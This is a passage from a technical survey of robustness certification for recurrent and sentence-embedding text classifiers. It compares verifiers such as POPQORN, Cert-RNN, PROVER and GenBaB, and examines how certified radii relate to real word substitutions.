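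Du and colleagues certified an online comment word by word, and their results show the pattern on text. The comment, which begins "this is a stupid idea", contains "is" three times, with certified radii of 0.0188 as the second word, 0.0320 as the eighth and 0.0334 as the tenth. The radii average 0.0191 for the first five words of the comment and 0.0468 for the last five. As with POPQORN's radii, loose bounds may not explain the entire difference.

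POPQORN bounds the two class scores separately, which loosens its result in the last step. Cert-RNN does the same, even though its zonotope records the error terms that the scores share. Ryou and colleagues' verifier, PROVER, bounds the difference between the scores directly. This takes one backward calculation per rival class, which is no more than separate bounds need. The benefit should grow with the length of the text, since every word that can push both scores in the same direction widens both separate ranges.

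### Constant bounds and planes from formulas

Interval bounds take the least computation, but they do not account for any dependence between numbers, and they certified none of the film reviews for Jia and colleagues' LSTM with standard training.

Ryou and colleagues tested constant bounds on two functions in a speech classifier, the square and the logarithm, which are applied to the signal before it reaches the LSTM. When they replaced the linear bounds on these functions with constants and changed nothing else, the share of recordings that PROVER certified fell from 86% to 61% for a very quiet perturbation (−90 decibels relative to the signal) and from 70% to 20% for a louder one (−80 decibels).

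Cert-RNN computes its planes from formulas. For $\tanh$ over a range, it takes the slope of the straight line between the curve's endpoints and finds the two lines with that slope that enclose the curve most tightly. Between 0 and 1, these lines are 0.082 apart. For $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$, Du and colleagues distinguish nine cases by the signs of the two ranges and derive the planes for each. The upper and lower planes must be parallel because Cert-RNN uses zonotopes, so they can't be tilted separately to fit the surface more closely from above and below.

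The next table shows results for LSTMs with 32 units that read a handwritten digit in one to seven steps, which Du and colleagues call layers. The "quick version" of Cert-RNN encloses $\sigma$ and $\tanh$ separately and then multiplies the results. Only one piece of the image may change at a time. The radii are in the $\infty$-norm, and the radius for each image is the smallest among its pieces. Running times are in brackets.

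| Steps | Quick version | POPQORN | Cert-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0132 (0.9 min) | 0.0152 (47 min) | 0.0187 (2.7 min) |
| 2 | 0.0132 (2.5 min) | 0.0147 (150 min) | 0.0176 (8.4 min) |
| 4 | 0.0071 (7.6 min) | 0.0093 (552 min) | 0.0095 (29 min) |
| 7 | 0.0031 (21 min) | 0.0054 (1,523 min) | 0.0056 (91 min) |

Cert-RNN's average radius is 23% larger than POPQORN's with one step but only 4% larger with seven, so for longer inputs the gain is almost entirely in speed. The quick version's radius falls from 71% of Cert-RNN's with one step to 55% with seven, as one would expect if its extra error terms compound.

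Cert-RNN was between 11 and 21 times faster than POPQORN on the nine LSTMs compared. The paper's text reports a speedup of 23 times for the smallest LSTM, but the times in its table give about 18. The text also reports "almost 19 times" for an LSTM with four steps, which is near the top of the range rather than a minimum.

Du and colleagues also certified three LSTMs on text, each with 32 units. The two that took words as input used published 100-dimensional word vectors. Only one word's or character's vector could change at a time, and the radius of a text is again the smallest radius among its words or characters.

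| Texts | Average length | Clean accuracy | Average radius | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 22 words | 82% | 0.0080 | 41 hours |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 34 words | 93% | 0.0117 | 65 hours |
| Web addresses, malicious or not | 48 characters | 98% | 0.0097 | 164 hours |

The times must be totals for all 1,000 sampled texts, because 41 hours per review would add up to more than four years. The average is therefore about two and a half minutes per review and ten minutes per web address. POPQORN took more than 24 hours on these LSTMs even for a single word, so the paper has no POPQORN radii for comparison.

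Cert-RNN's average radius for a vanilla RNN on the same film reviews was 0.0207, more than twice the LSTM's. Du and colleagues suspect that the LSTM's multiplications amplify the approximation error at each step. The LSTM itself could also be more fragile, but they did not attack the two networks to test this.

Their experiments with all pieces moving together cover only vanilla RNNs on digits. They state that POPQORN cannot handle this case, although Ko and colleagues had used it for their own image experiments. The figures also call for caution. For one network with seven steps, the average radius rises from 0.0037 to 0.0044 when all pieces may move, although the exact radius of an image cannot grow. Another row gives 0.0044 as the mean, standard deviation and running time, which suggests a copying error.

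### Planes from linear programs

PROVER finds its planes with linear programs, problems that ask for the best value of a linear expression under linear constraints. Standard solvers find the exact optimum quickly. For a lower plane, PROVER samples 100 random points $(v_i, z_i)$ in the rectangle of possible inputs and solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{A,B,C}\;& \sum_i \big(\sigma(v_i)\tanh(z_i) - (Av_i + Bz_i + C)\big)\\
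\text{subject to}\;& Av_i + Bz_i + C \le \sigma(v_i)\tanh(z_i) \text{ for every } i.
\end{aligned}
$$

This plane lies as close as possible to the surface at the sampled points, but it may cut through the surface between them. PROVER therefore computes the largest violation in the rectangle and shifts the plane by that amount. By Fermat's theorem, the largest violation must occur at a corner, at a point on an edge where the slope along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both slopes are zero. Ryou and colleagues derive an equation for each case, so PROVER needs to check only a short list of points.

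An upper plane for $v$ and $z$ between 0 and 1 shows why the shift is necessary. If the sample consists of only the four corners, $0.176v + 0.381z$ is an optimal solution. On the edge $v = 0$, however, the surface is $0.5\tanh(z)$. The slope of the difference is zero where

$$ 1 - \tanh^2(z) = 0.381/0.5, $$

which gives $z \approx 0.53$. There the surface is 0.041 above the plane, and no other point has a larger violation. The corrected bound is

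$$ \sigma(v)\tanh(z) \le 0.176v + 0.381z + 0.041. $$

With 100 sampled points instead of four, the shift is usually much smaller.

### Tuning the planes to the final margin

PROVER's basic variant, LP, uses the plane closest to the surface. That plane does not always give the best certificate, because the margin may depend mostly on one part of the rectangle. The second variant, OPT, therefore computes five candidates for each bound, one from points all over the rectangle and four from the triangles formed by halving the rectangle along each diagonal. Each candidate is valid over the entire rectangle.

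OPT then takes a weighted average of the candidates, with positive weights that add up to 1. An average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise the lower bound on the margin and stops once the bound is positive, or after 100 rounds. If it stops early, the bound may be loose but is still valid. POPQORN's gradient descent changes the coefficients of the planes themselves, so stopping it early can make the bound invalid.

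Ryou and colleagues illustrate the gain with a single LSTM step and two classes. The closest planes give an inconclusive lower bound of −0.11 on the margin, while the tuned averages raise it to 0.01, which is enough for a certificate.

The tuning has to run separately for each rival class. A classifier with the six coarse question classes needs up to five runs per question, and one with the 50 fine classes needs up to 49.

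To compare PROVER directly with POPQORN, Ryou and colleagues trained an LSTM with 32 units to read images of digits in seven steps, one piece at a time. They chose ten correctly classified images at random, a small sample because POPQORN is slow. For each piece, they searched for the largest $\infty$-norm radius each method could certify with the other six pieces fixed. They plot the radii but don't tabulate them. Both variants of PROVER certified clearly larger radii than POPQORN at every step, and OPT's were larger than LP's. With all three methods, the radii were smaller for early pieces than for late ones. For the first piece, LP took an average of 65 seconds per image, OPT 348 seconds and POPQORN 2,160 seconds.

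Ryou and colleagues then let every pixel change by up to 0.01 and varied the size of the LSTM. Each percentage is out of 100 images that the given network classified correctly.

| Steps | Units per layer | Layers | Certified by LP | Certified by OPT | OPT's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 s |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 s |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 s |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 92% | 93% | 27.0 s |
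| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 s |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 s |

Adding steps lowers the certified share the most. Going from four steps to seven lowers OPT's share from 91% to 63%, although the perturbation set is the same (784 pixels, each moving by up to 0.01). Greater width mainly increases the running time. Additional layers lower LP's share but not OPT's, and Ryou and colleagues suggest that this is because more planes give the tuning more freedom. Tuning also helps more as the perturbation grows. At 0.013 per pixel, LP certified 39% of the images for the two-layer LSTM and OPT certified 89%.

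PROVER has also handled longer inputs and larger networks. One LSTM, with two layers of 32 units, recognized spoken digits in recordings that averaged 14.7 steps. For the loudest perturbation tested, OPT certified twice as many recordings as LP. Another LSTM, with four layers of 256 units, classified human movements from sensor data.

*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepPrism, a verifier that modifies PROVER's linear programs. DeepPrism finds the upper and lower planes together by minimizing the volume between them, which depends only on the distance between the planes at the center of the rectangle. Lin and colleagues argue that PROVER loses precision by finding the planes one at a time. This is doubtful because no constraint in their program links the two planes, so solving for both at once should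 give the same planes as solving for each separately.

More substantially, DeepPrism also penalizes steeply tilted planes and can divide the rectangle into as many as 16 parts to obtain more candidates for the weighted average. Lin and colleagues report higher verification accuracy than earlier methods in image classification, speech recognition and sentiment analysis.

### Splitting ranges into cases

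Even the best pair of planes leaves a gap around a curved surface. A verifier can narrow the gap with branch-and-bound, which cuts a range in two and tries to prove the certificate for each part. On the range from 0 to 1, the straight line between the endpoints of $\tanh$ runs up to 0.082 below the curve. After a cut at 0.5, the largest gaps are 0.014 on the left and 0.023 on the right. Every possible input falls into one of the two parts, so the certificate holds if both proofs succeed. If one fails, the verifier can cut again.

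Splitting the input region removes only the slack in the bounds that comes from approximating the network. In the toy example of "city", "town" and "village", the score is already linear, so one of the parts will always contain the corner where the score is −0.05, however many times the verifier splits the rectangle.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of cases. For an LSTM with 32 units and seven steps, the verifier can choose from 1,120 ranges to cut, counting four gates and a cell state per unit and step. Ten cuts can produce 1,024 cases, so it matters which ranges the verifier cuts and where.

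Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this called GenBaB in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. It uses stored linear bounds to estimate how much each possible cut would improve the margin. It also looks up the best cutting point in a table, which takes about 13 minutes to compute and only has to be computed once per LSTM. Cutting a cell state can help in two places, since the cell state enters both a $\tanh$ and the next step's product with the forget gate.

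GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, a general verification tool. Shi and colleagues compared GenBaB with PROVER and with α,β-CROWN without splitting, using a 300-second limit. The first LSTM below is PROVER's seven-step digit classifier. Shi and colleagues trained the other two on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. The last column gives the number of images on which an attack failed.

| LSTM | PROVER | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | Upper bound |
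|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 7 steps, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| Photographs, 4 steps, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| Photographs, 4 steps, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

On the digits, GenBaB proved at least 84 images robust, so at least 21 of PROVER's 37 failures must have been due to slack in its bounds. Most of the improvement came from α,β-CROWN's better linear bounds, since splitting added only two images. Splitting helped much more on small image transformers, where in one case it raised the number of images proved robust from 3 to 72. Shi and colleagues had already removed the photographs that a simpler method could certify and those on which an attack succeeded, so the low counts for photographs are not certified accuracies.

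Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, split the ranges of the units that most influence the true class's score. They split the earliest units first, because a tighter range at an early step also tightens all later ones. They split each range at zero, where $\tanh$ changes from convex to concave. On image and pen-stroke data, they certified more inputs than without splitting, but only for vanilla RNNs, which have no gate products.

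### How far the methods reach

Whether the computation is manageable depends mainly on how many word vectors may move. Cert-RNN has produced radii for comments averaging 34 words when only one vector may move, so in that case an LSTM with 32 units should be manageable even for the longest TREC question, which has 37 words. However, the radii may be very small.

The evidence is less encouraging when all vectors may move. PROVER's spoken digits have about 15 steps, more than an average TREC question but far fewer than a full film review. GenBaB left 14 of the 98 unbroken digit images undecided, although each had only seven steps. On the photographs, which had only four steps, it left 86 of 100 undecided for the LSTM with 64 units. More computing time allows more cuts, but each cut can double the number of cases.

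*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) avoids enclosing each gate by using a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Jia and colleagues instead trained the LSTM so that simple interval bounds stay tight.

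## Checking whether the certified radius reaches any real word

Tighter bounds give larger certified radii, but even a large radius protects against a replacement word only if that word's vector lies within that distance of the original word's vector. If no other word is that close, the certificate is valid but covers only the original text.

### What lies inside the ball around "city"

For "Which city lies on the Danube?", the toy classifier has a 2-norm radius of 0.601 at "city". The table shows how far the other three words lie from "city" in each norm. Distances within the radius are in bold.

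| Word | Correct fine class | 1-norm | 2-norm | ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| country | country | **0.70** | **0.500** | **0.40** |
| village | city | **0.80** | **0.583** | 0.50 |
| town | city | **0.80** | 0.632 | 0.60 |
| *Certified radius* | | 0.85 | 0.601 | 0.425 |

The 2-norm ball around "city" contains "country", even though replacing "city" with "country" should change the prediction and doesn't. The ball does not contain "town", which the classifier handles correctly. In all three norms, "country" is closer to "city" than "town" is, so no radius includes "town" without also including "country". In the ∞-norm, "country" is the only replacement word in the certified ball.

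Fixing the classifier's mistake would make the radius smaller. A classifier that labels "country" correctly must change its label somewhere between "city" and "country", so its 2-norm radius at "city" is below 0.5. A ball that small contains neither "village" nor "town". A large radius can therefore be a sign that the classifier fails to make a distinction it should make.

Real word vectors have the same problem. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, is based on which words occur near each other in a large body of text. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that "good" and "bad" often appear in the same contexts, as in "the movie was good/bad", which brings their vectors close together. For a sentiment classifier, a ball around "good" that reaches "bad" would be a defect.

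### Same predictions, ten times the radius

The size of a radius also depends on the scale of the word vectors. Suppose someone multiplies every word vector by $s = 10$ and divides the LSTM's four input matrices, $W^{ix}$, $W^{fx}$, $W^{gx}$ and $W^{ox}$, by 10. For each of these matrices and any vector $x'$,

$$ \left(\tfrac{1}{s}W\right)(s\,x') = W x'. $$

Every pre-activation keeps its value, and so do the gates, the states and the class scores. The prediction on every text is the same as before. Distances, however, grow tenfold:

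$$ \|s\,x' - s\,x\|_p = s\,\|x' - x\|_p. $$

A ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the old vector corresponds to a ball of radius $10\epsilon$ around the new one, with the same predictions inside, so the exact radius is ten times as large.

The radius that POPQORN computes by bounding the class scores over such a ball grows by the same factor. The size of the ball enters the calculation through the terms $\epsilon\|w\|_q$, which don't change when $\epsilon$ is ten times as large and $w$ a tenth as large, so every range and every plane stays the same. In the toy example, the weights become (0.1, −0.1) and the radius becomes 6.01, but the classifier is no more robust than before, because the distances to "country" and "town" also grow, to 5.0 and 6.32.

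Word vectors in use differ in scale by more than a factor of ten. La Malfa and colleagues list the distance between the two words farthest apart in several sets of vectors. For 50-dimensional vectors, this distance is 0.664 for those trained together with the classifier in the Keras software library, 10.918 for GloVe and 13.947 for a version of GloVe trained on tweets. The radius of 0.55 that Ko and colleagues computed for "mountain" would be 83% of this distance for the Keras vectors but only 5% for GloVe.

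Rescaling the embeddings multiplies the radius and the distances between words by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. The radius at "city" is 1.20 times the distance to "country" and 0.95 times the distance to "town".

Stretching a single coordinate is harder to correct for. Suppose we multiply the first coordinate of every toy vector by 2.5 and divide its weight by 2.5. The predictions for all words again stay the same, but the 2-norm radius at "city" becomes $0.85/\sqrt{0.4^2 + 1} = 0.789$, while "town" is now at a distance of 0.781, "country" at 0.850 and "village" at 0.901. The ball now contains "town" but no longer contains "country" or "village". The words in a ball therefore depend partly on a choice of coordinates that has no effect on how the classifier treats any text, so even relative radii are safest to compare between classifiers that use the same word vectors.

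### Listing the words inside the ball

The remedy is to translate each radius back into words. Let $e(v)$ be the vector of word $v$, $x_t$ the original vector at position $t$, and $\epsilon_t$ the certified radius there. The words that the certificate covers at this position are

$$ \{\, v \text{ in the vocabulary} : \|e(v) - x_t\|_p \le \epsilon_t \,\}. $$

A report can give the number of words inside the certified ball, not counting the original, along with two ratios. The first is the radius divided by the distance to the nearest other word. If it is below 1, the ball contains no replacement. The second is the radius divided by the distance to the nearest acceptable replacement. For "city", the count is two and the ratios are 1.20 and 1.03.

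The list takes little computation. La Malfa and colleagues' GloVe vocabulary has 400,003 entries, so each position requires 400,003 distances.

If only one word may change, a simpler test is to try every vocabulary word at each position and run the classifier. For a question with ten words, this takes about four million evaluations, which is manageable for a small LSTM. The result is exact for all words, near and far, so a single-word radius adds no information about real replacements. The radius may still be useful for comparing positions, subject to the caveats about loose bounds.

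Enumeration becomes impractical when several words can change together, because two positions already allow $400{,}003^2$ pairs, or about 160 billion. This case requires bounds, but the certified radii are also smaller, so each ball is less likely to contain another word.

### The maximal safe radius

La Malfa and colleagues call the exact distance to the nearest change of prediction the maximal safe radius. Let $I$ be the set of positions that may change, and let $x_I$ be the vectors at those positions joined into one long vector. The maximal safe radius is the largest $\epsilon$ for which the classifier gives its original prediction on every $x'$ with

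$$ \|x'_I - x_I\|_p \le \epsilon $$

and all other positions unchanged. For a single position, this is the same ball that Ko and colleagues use. For several positions, it limits their combined movement, while Ko and colleagues let each vector move by up to $\epsilon$. If two vectors each move by 0.3 in the 2-norm, their combined movement is 0.42. A common radius of 0.4 therefore covers this change in Ko and colleagues' sense but not in La Malfa and colleagues'.

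La Malfa and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on this radius. They get the lower bound from POPQORN for LSTMs and from CNN-Cert, a similar tool, for convolutional networks.

The upper bound comes from a Monte Carlo tree search over real words. The first level of the tree changes one word, the second level two words, and so on. At each node, the program tries 1,000 replacements sampled from the original word's neighbours and records the largest drop in the classifier's confidence. It then expands the node with the best balance between a large drop and few earlier visits. A filter removes replacements whose part of speech does not fit the sentence. If a remaining replacement changes the prediction, its distance from the original is an upper bound.

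These two bounds can differ even if both methods work perfectly, because the lower bound covers all vectors while the upper bound covers only words. In the toy example, a perfect certificate would return 0.601, but a perfect word search would find nothing because none of the four words changes the prediction. The gap between the bounds is therefore due to the empty space between words as well as to loose bounds and missed counterexamples.

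### How close the counterexamples were

La Malfa and colleagues trained more than 20 networks on film reviews and news items. The convolutional networks had three layers, and the LSTMs had 256 units. The table shows their results for single-word replacements with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, averaged over 100 texts per dataset. Distances are fractions of the "diameter" of the vector space. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

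| Dataset | Lower bound | Words with a successful replacement | Upper bound | Implied distance of successful replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 0.018 | 5.1% | 0.951 | 0.04 |
| AG News | 0.005 | 10.8% | 0.898 | 0.06 |
| SST (review sentences) | 0.007 | 37.4% | 0.646 | 0.05 |
| NEWS (short news items) | 0.001 | 34.0% | 0.679 | 0.06 |

At first sight, the bounds seem almost useless. For SST, the upper bound is about 90 times the lower one. But whenever the search finds no replacement that changes the prediction, La Malfa and colleagues enter the full diameter, 1, as the upper bound for that word. If a share $p$ of the words has a successful replacement at an average distance $d$, the average upper bound is

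$$ U = p\,d + (1 - p), \quad \text{so} \quad d = \frac{U - 1 + p}{p}. $$

For SST, $d$ is 0.053, about eight times the lower bound. This calculation assumes that the paper's "per word" percentage is the share of words with a successful replacement. The description is ambiguous, but the similar values of $d$ in all four rows support this reading. The large upper bounds thus come mainly from words for which the search found no successful replacement. The values of $d$ are small partly because the search sampled only nearby words.

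The diameter is a crude yardstick. La Malfa and colleagues rescale each coordinate to run from 0 to 1, so in 50 dimensions the diameter is $\sqrt{50} = 7.07$. This is the diagonal of a cube, and there may be no two words at opposite corners. After the same rescaling, the toy vectors have a diagonal of 1.414, but the two farthest words, "city" and "town", are only 1.054 apart. More importantly, a fraction of the diameter doesn't show whether a word's nearest neighbour is inside the ball. A lower bound of 0.007 could cover dozens of words or none, depending on how close together they are.

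If the lower bound exceeds the whole diameter, however, the ball contains every word in the vocabulary, so no replacement at that position can change the prediction. La Malfa and colleagues found such positions in film reviews, using a convolutional network with 10-dimensional Keras vectors and a vocabulary of 88,587 words. The guarantee covers all replacements, whether or not the result is grammatical. They suggest that long reviews are more robust because the prediction depends on many words. By the same reasoning, such positions are unlikely in short questions, where a single word such as "city" may determine the class.

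In some cases, the more robust classifiers were also less accurate. For SST with Keras vectors, accuracy rose from 75.0% with five dimensions to 81.8% with 100, while the lower bound fell from 0.278 of the cube's diagonal to 0.002. The diagonal is 4.5 times as long with 100 dimensions, which explains part of the fall, but the bound also fell from 0.623 to 0.023 before dividing by the diagonal.

Allowing more words to change shrinks the bounds further. For AG News with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, the average lower bound (not divided by the diameter) was 0.040 when one word could change, 0.020 for two and 0.013 for three.

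One could instead move the word vectors, as La Malfa and colleagues did with counter-fitting, which brings synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. On AG News, it raised the lower bound from 0.026 to 0.088 for 10-dimensional Keras vectors, but only from 0.040 to 0.043 for 50-dimensional GloVe vectors. A synonym that moves closer can enter the ball even if the radius stays the same, so these figures do not show how many more synonyms fell inside.

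Some of the counterexamples are also disputable. Replacing "art" with "graffiti" in a positive review made one network output "negative", which looks like an error. Replacing "many" with "worst" in another positive review had the same effect, but this may well change the meaning enough to justify the new prediction. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that their filter checks syntax, not meaning. An upper bound can therefore be too low if it counts a correct change of prediction as a failure, just as a certificate is misleading if it covers "country".

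### Counting replaced words instead of measuring distance

Sun and Ruan (2023), in *TextVerifier*, avoid vector distances by measuring the safe radius in replaced words, a count known as the Hamming distance. They give each eligible word a list of synonyms, chosen with the help of counter-fitted vectors. TextVerifier first tries every replacement of one word, then every combination of replacements for two words, and so on. With $n$ eligible words and $z$ synonyms for each, the number of texts with exactly $p$ replacements is

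$$ \binom{n}{p} z^p. $$

Sun and Ruan's formula uses $n!/(n-p)!$ instead of the binomial coefficient, so it counts the same set of positions once for every order. With the binomial coefficient, ten eligible words with eight synonyms each give 80 texts with one replacement, 2,880 with two, 61,440 with three and more than a billion with all ten.

If every text at one level keeps the original label, TextVerifier raises the lower bound. Before moving to the next level, it also searches for a counterexample with more replacements by accumulating the most damaging synonyms. Any counterexample it finds gives an upper bound. A user can therefore stop the program early and still have a valid result. For example, if it has checked all texts with up to two replacements and has found a counterexample with five, the nearest counterexample has three, four or five replacements.

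When TextVerifier finds that the nearest counterexample has $p$ replacements, Sun and Ruan report $p$ as the safe radius, but the largest number of replacements that is always safe is $p - 1$. This distinction doesn't matter for continuous distances, because the largest safe radius equals the distance to the nearest counterexample. With word counts, it overstates the radius by one, which is a large error because counterexamples often need only a few replacements.

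A count of words does not depend on the scale of the vectors. TextVerifier also uses no planes or intervals, so approximation does not loosen its lower bound. It requires only the classifier's predictions and works for both LSTMs and transformers. However, the number of possible texts limits complete checks to a few replacements or very short inputs.

The guarantee covers only listed synonyms at eligible positions. Sun and Ruan use a standard language-processing library to exclude words that they consider insignificant. This step needs care in question classification, because if the filter removes "What" or "Who", the certificate does not cover some of the words that matter most for the class.

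### Regions that contain whole sentences

Many classifiers now work from a single vector for the whole sentence instead of separate word vectors. A pretrained transformer, the encoder, produces this vector, and a small network classifies it. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) certify regions around such sentence vectors and measure how many sentences have vectors inside those regions.

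They used two datasets. In the first, which contains 6,800 sentences, the classifier has to recognize when someone is asking whether they are talking to a robot. In the second, which contains 2,917 queries, it has to recognize medical queries so that a chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. The classifier was a small network with 30 inputs.

Casadio and colleagues compared two kinds of region. A cube is an ∞-norm ball that extends by $\epsilon$ in every coordinate around one sentence vector. A semantic box is the smallest box, in rotated coordinates, that contains a sentence and several machine-made variations of it, such as versions with a missing word or a rephrasing by a language model.

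They report two percentages for each kind of region. "Verifiability" is the share of regions in which the classifier provably gives the intended class everywhere. "Generalisability" is the share of newly altered test sentences whose vectors fall inside at least one region. The test set had 144,500 sentences for the robot questions and 11,209 for the medical queries. The table gives the results for a classifier with standard training.

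| Regions | Proved | Test sentences inside | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions: cubes, $\epsilon = 0.005$ | 88.67% | 1.95% | 1.7% |
| Robot questions: cubes, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 1.79% | 38.47% | 0.7% |
| Robot questions: boxes from word changes | 11.69% | 47.67% | 5.6% |
| Medical queries: cubes, $\epsilon = 0.005$ | 97.86% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| Medical queries: cubes, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 37.96% | 28.49% | 10.8% |
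| Medical queries: boxes from rephrasings | 61.57% | 28.74% | 17.7% |

A certification rate can be misleading on its own. Casadio and colleagues verified almost all of the small cubes for medical queries, but those cubes contain only ten of the 11,209 test sentences. The larger cubes contain many more sentences, but far fewer of these cubes can be verified. The comparison slightly favours the larger cubes, because their figures come from Marabou, a more precise verifier than ERAN, which approximates the network and was used for the small cubes.

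The last column is needed because generalisability counts all regions, including those where the proof failed. Casadio and colleagues say the verified boxes contain up to 47.67% of the new sentences, but that figure covers all boxes, and they proved only 11.69% of the boxes. The product of the two percentages estimates the share of sentences inside a proved region, assuming proved and unproved regions contain equally many. The true share could be higher or lower, and it would be a better figure to publish.

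Volume is a very poor guide to how much text a certificate covers, because shape matters as well as size. The boxes from word changes have an average volume of $1.28 \times 10^{-30}$, close to the $10^{-30}$ of the larger cubes, yet they contain more test sentences and are easier to prove. Together, these boxes fill only about $6 \times 10^{-23}$ of the smallest box around all the training sentences.

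Casadio and colleagues then trained the classifier against the worst points they could find inside the semantic boxes. Marabou now proved 45.12% of the word-change boxes for robot questions and 82.24% of the rephrasing boxes for medical queries. Test accuracy fell by about one percentage point on both datasets. By the same estimate as before, the proved boxes would contain 22% of the test sentences for robot questions and 24% for medical queries.

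These percentages are for machine-made variations of the training sentences, produced with many of the same tools used to shape the boxes. They do not measure how often a new user's question would fall inside a proved region.

A proved region can also contain sentences that belong to another class, like "country" in the ball around "city". Casadio and colleagues describe a user who likes chatting to a human and asks "are you one?". A language model rephrased this as a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation, which no longer asks whether the listener is human. If the vectors of both sentences lie in the same proved region, the classifier will treat the second sentence as a question about identity. Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error and propose reporting the share of regions in which it occurs.

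Such changes of meaning are not rare. Two annotators each checked 50 sentences from the robot dataset that the language model Vicuna had rephrased, and judged the original label wrong for 20% and 24% of them. For simple changes to characters and words, the figures were 1% and 5%. The annotators often disagreed about individual sentences, so the percentages are rough.

The proofs also cover only the small classifier behind the sentence encoder, and nothing guarantees where the encoder will place an unseen paraphrase. One can run the encoder on the paraphrase and check whether the resulting vector lies in a proved region, but one could then just run the classifier on that vector to get its prediction. If the model instead uses a fixed table of word vectors, the vector of every allowed replacement is known in advance, so a certificate can cover a list of words exactly.

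## Deciding which word replacements the certificate must cover

A certificate over lists of words does not have to cover the empty space between word vectors, but someone has to draw up the lists. Let $S(x,i)$ be the substitution set at position $i$ of a text $x$. The perturbation set contains every text that takes one word from each list:

$$ S(x) = S(x,1) \times S(x,2) \times \dots \times S(x,m). $$

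Evidence that all these texts deserve the same label has to come from how the replacement lists were built and from people who read the texts.

### Where the lists come from

For each word, Jia and colleagues take the eight nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors, which keep synonyms close together, as candidate replacements and drop any beyond a distance limit. The classifier uses different word vectors, so rescaling its embedding does not change the candidates.

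A language model, which assigns a probability to any stretch of text, then removes words that don't fit the context. A neighbour $w$ stays on the list for position $i$ if

$$ \log P(x_{i-6}, \dots, x_{i-1}, w, x_{i+1}, \dots, x_{i+6}) \;\ge\; \log P(x_{i-6}, \dots, x_{i+6}) - 5. $$

With natural logarithms, the filter allows the altered passage to be up to 148 times less probable than the original. It catches clumsy wording but not fluent replacements that change the label. For example, "Which country lies on the Danube?" is as fluent as the same question about a city, but its label is different.

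WordNet, a lexical database that groups synonyms by word sense, is another source of replacements. It lists "commend" for one sense of "recommend" and "urge" and "advocate" for another, so only "commend" suits "I highly recommend it". PWWS, an attack that uses WordNet, does not distinguish between senses. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 of its replacements in news items and found that about 20% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75% matched a wrong sense.

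Some attacks replace a word with one that shares its sememes, the basic units of meaning that linguists use to annotate words in a dictionary. Others hide a word and use a language model such as BERT to fill the gap, but the new word may fit the sentence without meaning the same as the original.

Chiang and Lee also found that a word's 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours included, on average, 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 in a wrong sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word. The other 27 or so were none of these. BERT's gap-filling did worse, with 0.08 synonyms in the right sense per 30 candidates and an occasional antonym.

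These figures understate how suitable the lists are for certification. Nobody rated the remaining 27 words, and WordNet synonymy is a stricter test than an unchanged label. For example, "town" can replace "city" in a question about the Danube without changing the label, even though it isn't a synonym. A list of eight should also contain a larger share of good replacements than a list of 30, because the closest words come first.

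### Fixing the lists to the original text

The lists used by Jia and colleagues go back to a genetic attack that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018. That attack changes one word at a time, then looks up neighbours and language-model scores again for the altered text. Changing one word can therefore allow or rule out changes elsewhere, and the attack can replace the same word repeatedly. Each step from "city" to "town", "district", "region" and "country" might look harmless, but replacing "city" with "country" changes the correct answer.

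Jia and colleagues avoid this drift by computing every list once, from the original text, and allowing at most one replacement per position. The perturbation set is then a fixed product of lists, which a proof can cover. However, the language model scores each replacement with all other words unchanged, so no step filters out bad combinations of replacements. For example, one altered review in their appendix contains "handsome movie" and then "I figured it was unthinkable how the am it".

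They also tested whether merging words could make certificates unnecessary. If a classifier gave every word and its neighbours the same vector, no listed replacement could change its output. But each neighbour must also share a vector with its own neighbours, so whole chains of words merge. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", which a classifier needs to tell apart to be useful for film reviews.

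Of the other 30,878 words, 24,389 have no neighbours in the lists, so the certificate covers no replacements for them. A classifier could exploit this by basing its predictions on these words, which the adversary may not change. To block the most obvious version of this shortcut, Jia and colleagues delete every word outside the 50,000 before passing the review to the classifier.

Basing the lists on the original text causes a problem in use, because the classifier's operator does not know whether someone has altered the text. Nearest-neighbour lists need not be symmetric. For example, "village" may be on the list for "hamlet" while eight closer words keep "hamlet" off the list for "village". A certificate computed for an altered text containing "village" would then not cover the original containing "hamlet". Adding each word to the lists of all its neighbours would make the neighbour lists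 symmetric, but the language-model filter can reintroduce the asymmetry.

### Whether readers keep the label

Human ratings of replacements vary widely, partly because researchers ask different questions. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that uses counter-fitted neighbours. Judges rated the similarity of its altered film-review sentences to the originals at 0.91 on average, on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar).

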